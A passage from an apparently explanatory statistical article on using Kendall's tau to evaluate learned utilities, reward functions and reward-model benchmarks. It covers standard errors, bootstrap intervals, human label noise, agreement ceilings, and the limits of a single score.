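Valz and McLeod, in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*, get the same result by listing the configurations in the order of one ranking. For the configuration in position j, they count the earlier configurations that the other ranking places after it. If all orders are equally likely, this count is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to j − 1, and the counts are independent. The number of discordant pairs is the sum of these counts, so its variance is the sum of their variances.

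For related rankings we usually don't know ζ₁, but we can find an upper bound. Split the n configurations at random into n/2 separate pairs. These pairs share nothing, so their scores are independent and the average score has variance

(1 − τ²)/(n/2) = 2(1 − τ²)/n.

Tau is the average of this estimate over every way of splitting the configurations into separate pairs, and averaging estimates that have the same variance can't increase the variance. Tau computed from the 10,000 configurations is therefore at least as precise as an estimate from 5,000 independent pairs. *Comparison of correlation-based measures of concordance in terms of asymptotic variance* (2020) gives a worst-case variance of 2/n for the estimate from separate pairs, which equals this bound when tau is 0.

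The table applies the formulas to the learned utility f₁ + f₂ and the true utility f₁ + 2f₂ on the unit square, where tau is 0.792. Its figures are standard errors, the square roots of the variances. We can also calculate ζ₁ exactly here, by integrating the area of the region where the two utilities disagree about a given configuration, which gives 13/960, or about 0.0135.

| Configurations | Pairs | If pairs were independent | If rankings were unrelated | Upper bound | Actual |
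|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.017 | 0.098 | 0.122 | 0.037 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.0017 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 0.00009 | 0.0067 | 0.0086 | 0.0023 |

With 10,000 configurations, treating the pairs as independent would make the standard error about 27 times too small. The upper bound is more than three times the actual error in every row. Guaranteeing a standard error of 0.01 from the bound alone would require about 7,500 configurations, but in this example about 550 would be enough.

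### Turning the error into an interval

*On the Distribution of the Rank Correlation Coefficient-Tau* (Hoffding, 1947) showed that tau is approximately normal in large samples, even when the rankings are related. A 95 percent interval is then roughly tau plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 500 configurations in the example, the interval is 0.79 ± 0.02.

A common mistake is to use the standard error formula for unrelated rankings to build an interval around a nonzero tau. Real Statistics' *Kendall's Tau Normal Approximation* notes that its standard error assumes no correlation, but uses it around a tau of −0.524 to get an interval from −0.901 to −0.147. A reader of that page did the same with a tau of 0.727 from 12 people and got an upper limit of 1.16, above tau's maximum of 1. The formula suits a test of whether tau is 0, but around any other value the standard error it gives can be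 too large, as in the table, or too small.

A better standard error comes from the held-out set itself. Each configuration's scores are averaged over the other n − 1, and the standard error is the standard deviation of these averages multiplied by 2/√n. *ROCKET* (2015) builds confidence intervals for a more complicated model from the same kind of averages. *Confidence intervals for Kendall's tau* (1997) simulated samples of 10, 50 and 200 and found that intervals based on a consistent estimate of the variance had the best coverage, meaning how often an interval contains the true value. The simulation included population taus only up to 0.71. Learned utilities often score higher, and at those values the normal approximation is less reliable in small samples.

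The *bootstrap* gives an interval without the formula. The program draws n configurations from the held-out set with replacement, computes tau on them, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of these tau values form the interval, which can't extend beyond −1 or 1.

The program must resample configurations rather than pairs, because resampling pairs would wrongly treat the pairs as independent. If the configurations come in groups, such as versions of one product, it should resample whole groups.

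Drawing with replacement also pairs some configurations with their own copies, in about one pair in n. Tau-a counts these pairs as ties, which with 50 configurations would lower a score of 0.79 to about 0.775. The program can leave these pairs out or use tau-b, which drops them because both utilities tie them.

### Comparing two models on the same configurations

Comparing the separate intervals of two learned utilities to see which is better wastes information if both were scored on the same held-out set. A configuration that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, so their scores tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample, and much of the sampling error cancels out in the difference between them.

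For two scores τ₁ and τ₂, the variance of the difference is

Var(τ₁ − τ₂) = Var(τ₁) + Var(τ₂) − 2Cov(τ₁, τ₂).

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 0.010 and come from separate held-out sets, the standard error of their difference is 0.014. If the models share a held-out set and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.0045. A difference of 0.015 would then be more than three standard errors instead of about one.

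To bootstrap the difference between two models, the program draws one set of configurations, scores both models on it, records the difference in tau, and repeats. If the resulting interval excludes 0, the difference is probably not an accident of the held-out sample. A direct formula instead subtracts the second model's score from the first's for each pair, which gives 0 when both are right or both are wrong and ±2 when only one is right. It then averages these differences for each configuration and proceeds as before. *Hypothesis tests for structured rank correlation matrices* (2020) gives the underlying theory that several taus from one sample are jointly approximately normal.

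Applying a standard test for two proportions to the counts of pairs that only one model gets right would overstate the evidence for a difference between the models, because that test again assumes that the pairs are independent. With 500 configurations there could be thousands of such pairs, and a tiny difference would look certain.

The same method can test whether a learned utility beats a baseline such as equal weights. The tester scores both on the same configurations and computes an interval for the difference between their scores.

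### Variation between training runs

All of these intervals treat the learned utility as fixed. That's right if the bank has already fitted one and wants to know how well it ranks configurations. But showing that one learning method is better than another also requires accounting for how much the result varies between training runs.

In the 2016 experiment, the questions and the approximation of the likelihood both depended partly on chance. Two runs of the same method could therefore learn different utilities, even though the simulated user answered consistently. The published means of five runs don't show how much the runs differed.

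Suppose five runs score 0.84, 0.89, 0.87, 0.91 and 0.86. Their mean is 0.874 and their standard deviation is 0.027, so the standard error of the mean is 0.027/√5 = 0.012. With only five values, a 95 percent interval for the mean uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives 0.874 ± 0.034. The standard deviation is also uncertain. If the scores are roughly normal, its 95 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

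The difference between random search and single entropy for f₁ + 2f₂ is 0.021. If both methods varied this much between runs, the standard error of the difference would be 0.017, so the difference would be too small to show which method was better. The largest gap in the results, 0.0685 between random search and pair entropy for f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃, would be about four standard errors. We don't know the actual variation, and it probably differs between methods and test utilities.

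The two sources of error need different remedies. When R runs share one held-out set, the variance of their mean score is approximately

held-out variance + (variance between runs)/R.

More configurations reduce only the first term, the held-out sampling error, and more runs reduce only the second, the variation between runs. At a tau of 0.874, the upper bound on the held-out standard error is 0.0069 for 10,000 configurations. Combined with the 0.012 from the invented runs, the total standard error is at most 0.014. Quadrupling the number of configurations would reduce the total only to about 0.0126, while quadrupling the number of runs would reduce it to about 0.009. The number of runs matters even more when comparing methods, because much of the held-out error cancels out.

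Having only five runs in 2016 therefore probably limited the reliability of the results more than the size of the held-out set did. Random search would have been the easiest to run more times, because it takes the least computation of the three methods. Wang and colleagues repeat each of their optimisation experiments 20 times and plot the mean with its standard error. Using 20 runs instead of five halves the standard error and makes the estimate of the spread much more reliable.

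## Scoring against people's comparisons when the true utility is unknown

When the bank tests a learned utility on its own staff, it can't compute the true utility. It can only collect more answers, keep them out of the fitting and measure the fraction that the learned utility predicts correctly. People make mistakes and sometimes want different things, so even a learned utility that describes them perfectly will usually score below 1.

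When a person gives separate comparisons, the score is tau over only the pairs they compared. A person can also rank a few options. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare four AI-generated designs for the same brief, two at a time, and turned each designer's six answers into a ranking. Ratings can also be used because two options with different ratings form an ordered pair and two with the same rating form a tie.

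### How mistakes lower the score

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the pair. For one pair, let s be 1 if the learned utility orders it correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The pair scores s when the person's answer is right and −s when it is wrong, so its expected score is

(1 − e)s − es = (1 − 2e)s.

Averaging over all pairs gives

expected score = (1 − 2e) × τ.

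At e = 0.2, a perfect learned utility scores 0.6, and one with a true tau of 0.8 scores 0.48. A tester who knows e can divide the score by 1 − 2e to estimate the true tau, but dividing by 0.6 also makes the standard error 1.67 times as large.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work that puts realistic disagreement between human labellers at around 25 percent. If two labellers make mistakes independently, each with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Disagreement of 25 percent therefore implies that e is about 0.146, which makes the highest expected score 0.71. Treating 25 percent as the error rate would wrongly give 0.5.

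Descriptions of simulated noise need similar care. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates an annotator by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each utility difference, and describes roughly 30 percent of pairs as ambiguous, meaning that the noise can change the answer. Under its settings, the utility differences have a standard deviation of about 6.3. We calculate that the noise reverses only about 2.5 percent of answers, so a perfect model would still score about 0.95.

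### Mistakes on close pairs

People rarely get easy comparisons wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, mistakes become rarer as the utility gap grows.

*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) proves a more general result. In its model, a person adds an independent random error to each option's utility and ranks the options by the totals. The errors have a variance of at most V and follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the normal and the logistic. For two options whose utilities differ by ε, the probability of the right order exceeds that of the wrong order by at least the smaller of 2/3 and ε/√(6V). For small gaps, this guaranteed advantage is proportional to ε, and the number of answers needed to detect it grows as 1/ε², so halving the gap requires about four times as many.

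If the error rate eᵢ varies between pairs, pair i has an expected score of (1 − 2eᵢ)sᵢ. The expected score therefore gives full weight to pairs that people always get right and no weight to pairs on which they guess. Suppose half the pairs are close, with an error rate of 40 percent, and people never get the other half wrong. The average error rate is still 20 percent.

| Learned utility | True tau | Expected score | Expected score divided by 0.6 |
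|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on every pair | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Correct on all easy pairs and 60% of close ones | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Correct on all close pairs and 60% of easy ones | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

A perfect learned utility still scores 0.6, but dividing by 0.6 no longer gives the true tau of the other two utilities. Learned utilities tend to make their mistakes on close pairs, so this correction will usually overstate their tau.

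Giving close pairs less weight is often reasonable, because the user loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two similar options. Alovisetti and colleagues build this into their definition of an ε-accurate ranking, which may misorder two options only if their utilities differ by less than ε. They contrast it with Kendall's tau, which does not depend on the size of the utility difference.

A large gap in utility doesn't always make a pair easy to order, though. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a robot's reward from camera images. It ordered more than 80 percent of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1, but did worse on larger differences. Krack and colleagues explain that two images can look almost the same even though the robot has dropped the object in one of them.

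People may find such pairs hard as well. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models mistakes that become more likely when two recordings of behaviour are similar, or when they differ mainly in features that people judge unreliably. A utility learned from the same people's answers could reproduce these mistakes, which would then count as correct when scored against the held-out answers.

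### Estimating the highest reachable score

One way to estimate the ceiling is to ask people some of the questions twice. Let R be the share of repeated questions that get the same answer both times, minus the share that get different answers. If the two answers to a question are independent, R is on average the mean of (1 − 2eᵢ)². The ceiling is the mean of 1 − 2eᵢ, the expected score of a perfect learned utility. Each 1 − 2eᵢ lies between 0 and 1 if people are right at least half the time, and so

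R ≤ ceiling ≤ √R.

In the example with close and easy pairs, R is (0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.52, so the ceiling is between 0.52 and 0.72. The actual ceiling is 0.60. The upper bound is exact if all pairs have the same error rate, and the lower bound is exact if people either know the answer or guess. People who repeat an answer because they remember it will make R too high, so the tester should leave time between the two questions and swap the positions of the options.

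The same bounds apply to answers from two people if they have the same preferences and their answers differ only because of mistakes. If they disagree on 25 percent of pairs, R is 0.5 and the ceiling is between 0.5 and 0.71.

Combining several people's answers raises the score that a perfect learned utility can get. If five people each make independent mistakes on 20 percent of pairs, their majority is right on 94.2 percent, and a perfect learned utility scores 0.88 against it. A sixth person with the same error rate would agree with the majority on only 76.5 percent of pairs, a score of 0.53. A learned utility can therefore predict a group's majority better than another person does. When a person is scored for this comparison, the majority should exclude their own vote, because including it inflates their agreement. One of the original five would agree with the majority on 81 percent of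 pairs.

Zhu and colleagues report a single-rater ceiling of 74.1 percent pairwise accuracy for their panels of five designers. A small neural network trained on the designers' answers reached 61.1 percent, which they describe as approaching the ceiling. Converted to tau, the network's score is 0.22 and the ceiling is 0.48, so the network got less than halfway from chance to the ceiling.

When ratings are averaged, the highest correlation a model can reach depends on how many people rate each option. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses Pearson and Spearman correlations to score a model against ratings of how safe the places in images look. It estimates the reliability of a single rating at 0.138. Averaging k ratings raises the reliability to 0.138k/(1 + 0.138(k − 1)), and the highest reachable correlation is the square root of that reliability.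 This ceiling is 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.737 with the study's average of 7.4 ratings. The model's Pearson correlation was 0.262, so noisy ratings explain only part of its low score.

Another method is to recompute the reference ranking with only as much data as the test uses. Diddee and colleagues did this by ranking language models again on random subsets of the reference questions. The bank could rank its configurations from a large set of staff answers, then again from a separate set as small as the one used in the test. Tau between the two rankings would show roughly how much the small set limits the score.

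The answers used to estimate the ceiling should be different from those used to score the model, because otherwise the ceiling partly fits the noise in the test. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) therefore splits each item's annotators into two groups, one for each purpose. The paper treats a model score significantly above the ceiling as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test answers have leaked, or that the two measurements are not comparable.

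High agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy if the annotators share biases. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used language models to produce the annotations behind its preference pairs. Repeating the process with other language models kept the direction of 91.7 percent of pairs and reversed 1.2 percent. The labels therefore depend little on which language model produced them, but people could still disagree with all of the models.

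### Cycles and disagreement

Suppose a manager prefers system X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A utility can match at most two of these three answers, so the best possible tau on these pairs is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The cycle may come from a single mistake, in which case asking again will probably remove it. If it persists, the manager's preferences don't correspond to any utility.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. If one person ranks the systems X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Three people ranking three systems at random would produce a majority cycle one time in 18, so a tester should compare the number of cycles with the number expected by chance.

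Zhu and colleagues compare designers' rankings with chance, using exact calculations for five people ranking four options at random. They measure the average tau between designers, the size of the majorities and the frequency of cycles. For each of their nine criteria, at least two of these measures differed significantly from chance. Agreement was moderate, close to the level in datasets of food and film preferences. They point out that similar overall disagreement can come from random answers, a weak shared preference or groups with consistent but incompatible tastes.

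Some benchmarks remove the cycles before scoring. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected about 94,000 human comparisons of answers to questions about videos. They combined these into a graph with 57,998 preferences and deleted preferences until no cycles remained, which left 45,036. The deleted 22 percent came from conflicting comparisons, so a score against the remaining order is less informative about the most disputed pairs. The final ranking may also be arbitrary for pairs that the remaining graph doesn't order.

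Combining everyone's answers into one ranking can hide a conflict between groups. If 60 percent of staff want one order and 40 percent want the reverse, a learned utility that follows the majority has a tau of 1 with the first group and −1 with the second, and the average of 0.2 describes neither group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) computes tau against each group's order separately, which is better whenever the groups are known.

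If the tester uses a consensus ranking, it helps to check first how well the annotators agree. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) scores automated judges by tau and Spearman's correlation against the consensus of four annotators, and measures the annotators' agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. W ranges from 0 to 1, but it averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, so a value around 0.3 would indicate poor agreement.

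### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

In reinforcement learning, a program learns behaviour that earns a high total reward, so a badly chosen reward function can teach it the wrong behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to check a reward function against a person's preferences without a true reward. The person compares *trajectories*, which are records of what the program did and what happened. The reward function orders the same trajectories by their *return*, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is

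TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. This is tau-b on the pairs that the person compared, so a partial ranking is enough. The definition assumes that the person's preferences contain no cycles.

The person can also compare gambles between trajectories. In a driving example, arriving safely has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would probably stay parked. The other five pairs among these four options are in the right order, which gives a TAC of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The gamble tests the size of the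 penalty for crashing, because the designer would have to set that return below −90 to correct the remaining pair.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does *potential-based shaping*, a common way to speed up learning, if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of the state. Over an unlimited number of steps, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Both returns in such a pair therefore change by the same amount and keep their order. If the starting states or distributions differ, the order can reverse. For example, returns of 5 and 4 become 2 and 4 if Φ is 3 at the first starting state and 0 at the second.

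Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. Participants repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. Each participant did this under three conditions.

| Information given | Share of correct choices | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
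| Reward functions and TAC | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, TAC and a plot of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward function performed better. Participants could consult an "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories, but this ranking came from the same performance measure used to judge their choices. The study is therefore good evidence that the coefficient makes a ranking easier to use, but it provides little evidence of how well the coefficient works when a real expert makes mistakes. For this task, coefficients computed from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those computed from 1,200.

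In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used real human preferences. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft, and 11 practitioners then set the eight weights of a reward function to match those preferences. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change, and agents trained on their final weights reached the landing pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the five who didn't see it. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

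The same paper turns the coefficient into a training loss. Counting correct pairs gives a program no gradient to follow, because a small change in the reward usually leaves every pair in the same order. *Soft-TAC* replaces the count with a smooth function, the average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. The loss is 1 minus this average. As α grows, tanh approaches a step from −1 to 1 and the average approaches the TAC. For a finite α, however, the loss does depend on the scale of the rewards.

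Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, label noise doesn't change the best reward function as long as every pair's error rate is below one half, even if the rates differ. This fits the earlier formula, in which each pair has a positive weight of 1 − 2eᵢ, so a function that orders every pair correctly gets the highest score. Their analysis assumes that the model can represent such a function. If it can't, noise may change which imperfect function scores highest, as it did for the two learned utilities with a true tau of 0.6.

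In the experiments, Soft-TAC did about as well as the usual cross-entropy loss, or better. Agents trained with Soft-TAC reached the landing pad in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 50 percent for agents trained with cross-entropy, but this difference was not significant. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC agents had an average lap time of 270.7 seconds, significantly faster than the cross-entropy agents' 277.7 seconds. However, the preferences in that test came from recorded lap times, not from people.

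### One tau for each prompt

Annotators of language-model responses usually compare only responses to the same prompt. They might compare two answers to a tax question, but they rarely compare a tax answer with a poem. These comparisons therefore don't determine the level of the reward for each prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves their order within that prompt unchanged, but it can change a tau computed across prompts. The tester should compute tau separately for each prompt and then average the results.

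Four responses make six pairs, so without ties tau can take only seven values: −1, −2/3, −1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If a reward model orders the four responses at random, tau on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.49, by the formula for unrelated rankings. Averaging tau over 240 prompts reduces the standard error to about 0.03. A bootstrap should resample whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt share its difficulties.

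*IF-RewardBench* applies this approach to 842 instructions, with about seven responses each. Every instruction has a checklist of constraints, such as a word limit or a required tone, and annotators judged whether each response satisfies each constraint. One response ranks above another only if it satisfies all the same constraints and at least one more. Annotators then reviewed these preferences and kept only the 71.2 percent that two of them independently confirmed. These form a *preference graph* for each instruction, with an average of about 11 ordered pairs. The score is the mean tau-b over the graphs.

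| Judge | Tau-b with checklist | Tau-b without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.133 |

With the checklist, the judge checks each constraint and the program ranks responses by the share satisfied; otherwise the judge assesses whole responses. *IF-RewardBench* tests dedicated reward models only without the checklist, so the score of the Skywork model, which has the highest average among them, is not directly comparable with the human score. The general models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

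These preferences are all dominated pairs, meaning that the preferred response does at least as well as the other on every constraint and better on at least one. A judge that checks every constraint correctly will order all the pairs correctly, however it weighs the constraints. The benchmark therefore tests whether judges notice violations, but gives little evidence of how they would handle a response that is better in tone but too long.

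Ties also make the human score harder to interpret. Two responses tie if the judge thinks they satisfy the same number of constraints. If tau-b covers only the pairs in the graph, a judge that never reversed a pair but tied 43 percent of them would score √0.57 ≈ 0.755, the same as the human baseline. We therefore can't convert 0.755 into a pairwise accuracy without knowing the number of ties.

A judge's own answers can also be noisy. Taking the majority of five answers from GLM-4.6 raised its score with the checklist from 0.422 to 0.484, and using more than five didn't help.

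Other recent benchmarks with several responses per prompt mostly emphasise measures other than tau. Yang and colleagues report tau only in an appendix. Their main measure is best-of-four accuracy, the share of prompts for which the reward model ranks the best response first. *RMGAP* (2026) reports best-of-four accuracy, pairwise accuracy and a measure of ranking consistency that uses different versions of each prompt. Each prompt has one preferred and three rejected responses, so the labels order only three of the six pairs. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) compares research reports in groups of two, three or four, and counts how often a model identifies the best report and how often it gets the whole order right.

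The same reward model can score very differently on these measures. If it swaps the best two of four responses, its tau is 0.67 but its best-of-four accuracy is 0. If it puts the best response first and reverses the other three, its tau is 0 but its best-of-four accuracy is 1. Random guessing gives an average tau of 0, a best-of-four accuracy of 25 percent, and the correct order of all four in 4.2 percent of cases.

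In the two benchmarks by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 picks the best of four responses for 87.1 percent of the image prompts but only 50.1 percent of the video prompts. The video questions may be harder, but some of the difference may also be noise in the reference rankings, because the video rankings come from crowd workers whose answers often conflicted. Repeating a sample of the comparisons would help show how much of the difference is noise.

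## What one score can show about the whole domain

Dewancker and colleagues tested the learned utility on the whole range of metric values because they wanted it to be "consistent over the entire domain". That phrase could mean that the utility orders most pairs of configurations correctly, or that it orders every pair correctly.

Kendall's tau on held-out configurations estimates how reliably the learned utility orders random pairs from the sampling distribution. In *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis study the *ranking risk*, the probability that a ranking rule misorders a random pair. Without ties, tau is 1 minus twice this risk. If the learned utility ordered every pair correctly, tau would be 1 under every sampling distribution, but a tau close to 1 under one distribution doesn't show that the utility orders every pair correctly.

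### Large mistakes that barely change tau

The table starts from a learned utility that ranks 10,000 configurations perfectly and makes one change at a time.

| Change to the perfect ranking | Discordant pairs | Tau | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbours throughout (1st with 2nd, 3rd with 4th and so on) | 5,000 | 0.9998 | 2nd best |
| Reverse the order of the best 100 | 4,950 | 0.9998 | 100th best |
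| Move the worst 10 to the top | 99,900 | 0.996 | 10th worst |
| Move the best 100 to the bottom, in reverse order | 994,950 | 0.960 | 101st best |

Reversing the top 1 percent changes the order only of pairs within that top 1 percent. These make up 0.01² of all pairs, or one in 10,000, so tau is 1 − 2 × 0.0001 = 0.9998. Swapping neighbours throughout the ranking gives the same score to four decimal places, although it moves each configuration by only one place.

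In the third row, the learned utility ranks the worst 0.1 percent of configurations above all the others. A random pair contains one configuration from each group with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002, so tau is still 0.996. But a program that picks the configuration with the highest learned utility will choose one of the ten worst.

The last row is the worst case for errors confined to a region of probability p. A random pair has at least one configuration in the region with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². An error can change the score of such a pair from +1 to −1 at most, so errors in the region can lower tau by no more than

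2(2p − p²).

For p = 0.01 this is 0.04, whatever the learned utility does there.

A learned utility can completely reverse the order of the best 22 percent of configurations and still have a tau of 0.9 if it gets every other pair right, since 1 − 2 × 0.22² is about 0.9. With a tau of 0.9615, the best score of 2016, it could reverse the best 14 percent. The score alone doesn't rule out this mistake, although the model used in 2016 couldn't make it because it always orders dominated pairs correctly.

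Clémençon and Vayatis make the same objection to the AUC in *Ranking the Best Instances*. The AUC gives all misordered pairs equal weight, so two rankings with the same number of misordered pairs get the same score, even if the mistakes are in very different places.

A region's probability also depends on the sampling distribution. If a region made up 1 percent of the test but makes up half of what the bank can achieve with its future systems, the maximum fall in tau rises from 0.04 to 1.5, so a tau of 1 could become −0.5.

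### Regions that no test point reaches

The test may also miss a region entirely. If the region has probability p, n random points all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, this is 37 percent. The tester would need about 30,000 points to have a 95 percent chance of hitting the region.

Sampling one configuration from the region may not be enough to reveal an error there. If the learned utility reverses the order inside the region but ranks the region correctly against the other configurations, only a pair with both members inside the region shows the mistake. A sample of 10,000 points has a 74 percent chance of including at most one from the region, and so of missing this mistake.

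Smaller held-out sets can miss much larger regions. A set of 500 random configurations has a 61 percent chance of containing none from the worst 0.1 percent. If it contains none, the learned utility in the third row of the table would get a perfect score.

A region can have low probability without being unusual. With 14 independent, uniform metrics, only one configuration in 16,384 is in the upper half of the range on every metric, and a sample of 10,000 random configurations has a 54 percent chance of missing this region. Yet the region contains many of the configurations users would most want.

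Even if the held-out sample includes a configuration that the learned utility misjudges, the error can go unnoticed. Misordering one configuration against all 9,999 others lowers tau by only 0.0004, which is less than the standard error of 0.0023 in the earlier example with 10,000 configurations. The tester would have to look at that configuration's own score to see the problem.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the same limit applies to systems such as self-driving cars. Confidence in a failure rate below ε requires at least 1/ε random trials, so a car maker that can accept one crash per 100 million miles would need to drive at least that far. The 37 percent figure shows why 1/ε is only a minimum.

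Medical researchers use the *rule of three* for this problem. If none of n patients has an adverse event, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events doesn't show that a treatment never causes them. Applying the rule to tau requires independent pairs, and 10,000 configurations form only 5,000 pairs that share no configuration. A perfect tau therefore supports the claim that the learned utility misorders at most 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent, of random pairs.

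### What the tester can claim

The claim has the same form when the learned utility makes mistakes in the test. In the example with true utility f₁ + 2f₂ and learned utility f₁ + f₂, a sample of 10,000 configurations would typically give a tau of about 0.792 ± 0.0045. The tester could then say with 95 percent confidence that the learned utility misorders between 10.2 and 10.6 percent of pairs drawn uniformly from the unit square.

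A high tau also limits how many configurations can be badly misplaced. At a tau of 0.96, the learned utility misorders 2 percent of pairs, so the average configuration is in the wrong order with 2 percent of the others. At most 4 percent of configurations can be in the wrong order with more than half of the others, because otherwise the average would exceed 2 percent.

But tau doesn't show where the mistakes are, and no finite random sample can show that there are none. How much this matters depends partly on the model. A flexible neural network can be accurate almost everywhere and wrong in a region where it had no training data. A weighted sum can't fail this way when the true utility is also a weighted sum, because whether it orders a pair correctly depends only on the differences between the two configurations, not on where they are. Its mistakes are concentrated in certain trade-offs,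 such as those along the earlier arc of the frontier where tau was −1.

### Looking inside the average

The tester can learn more from the same held-out set by checking which pairs are discordant, for example by plotting the share of discordant pairs against the gap in true utility. We can calculate this share exactly for the unit-square example, where true utility runs from 0 to 3.

| Gap in true utility | Share of all pairs | Discordant | Tau |
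|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 20.6% | 34.6% | 0.31 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 19.3% | 13.7% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 16.9% | 3.6% | 0.93 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 14.0% | 0.3% | 0.99 |
| Above 1 | 29.2% | 0% | 1.00 |

About 94 percent of the mistakes involve a gap below 0.5, so for a user who cares little about small differences, this learned utility is better than its tau of 0.79 suggests. In the plot for the utility that moves the worst 0.1 percent to the top, the share of misordered pairs rises with the gap instead. If true utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that utility misorders 0.2 percent of all pairs, but 2 percent of those with a gap above 0.9 and 19 percent of those with a gap above 0.99. A rise like this is a clear warning, even when tau is 0.996.

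If the true utility is unknown, the tester can use the gap in the learned utility instead. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) did this for automatic scores of text summaries in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. On one dataset, BERTScore had a tau of 0.77 with human ratings over all pairs of summarisation systems, but only 0.42 on the 20% of pairs with the closest scores. Another measure, ROUGE-1, had a tau of 0.45 over all pairs and 0.08 on pairs less than half a point apart, about the size of improvement researchers typically report.

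Those last figures are uncertain. The dataset's 16 systems give 120 pairs, and a tau of 0.08 on the closest 24 means that about 13 are ordered correctly and 11 incorrectly. The human ratings of close systems are also noisy. Still, the direction is as expected. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) recommends regularly collecting human judgements of the newest systems, which tend to be close in quality, and testing whether automatic scores can distinguish them.

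Mapping the ranking mistakes shows where in the domain they occur. For each configuration, the program computes the share of other configurations that the learned utility ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then plots that share against the metrics. This takes little extra work because the standard error of tau already uses these shares. In the example, the share is 12.5 percent at the centre of the unit square, 25 percent at the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), and zero at the best and worst corners. The learned utility is therefore least reliable for configurations that are very good on one metric and very bad on the other.

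The tester can also compute tau separately by region or by band of true utility. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) compares automatic scores with human ratings for only the k systems that people rated highest. On two datasets, the correlation fell as k got smaller and sometimes became negative. On a third, the correlation rose for several of the scores. Narrower bands usually lower tau for reasons unrelated to a score's quality, but a tester couldn't have predicted these different patterns from the overall correlations.

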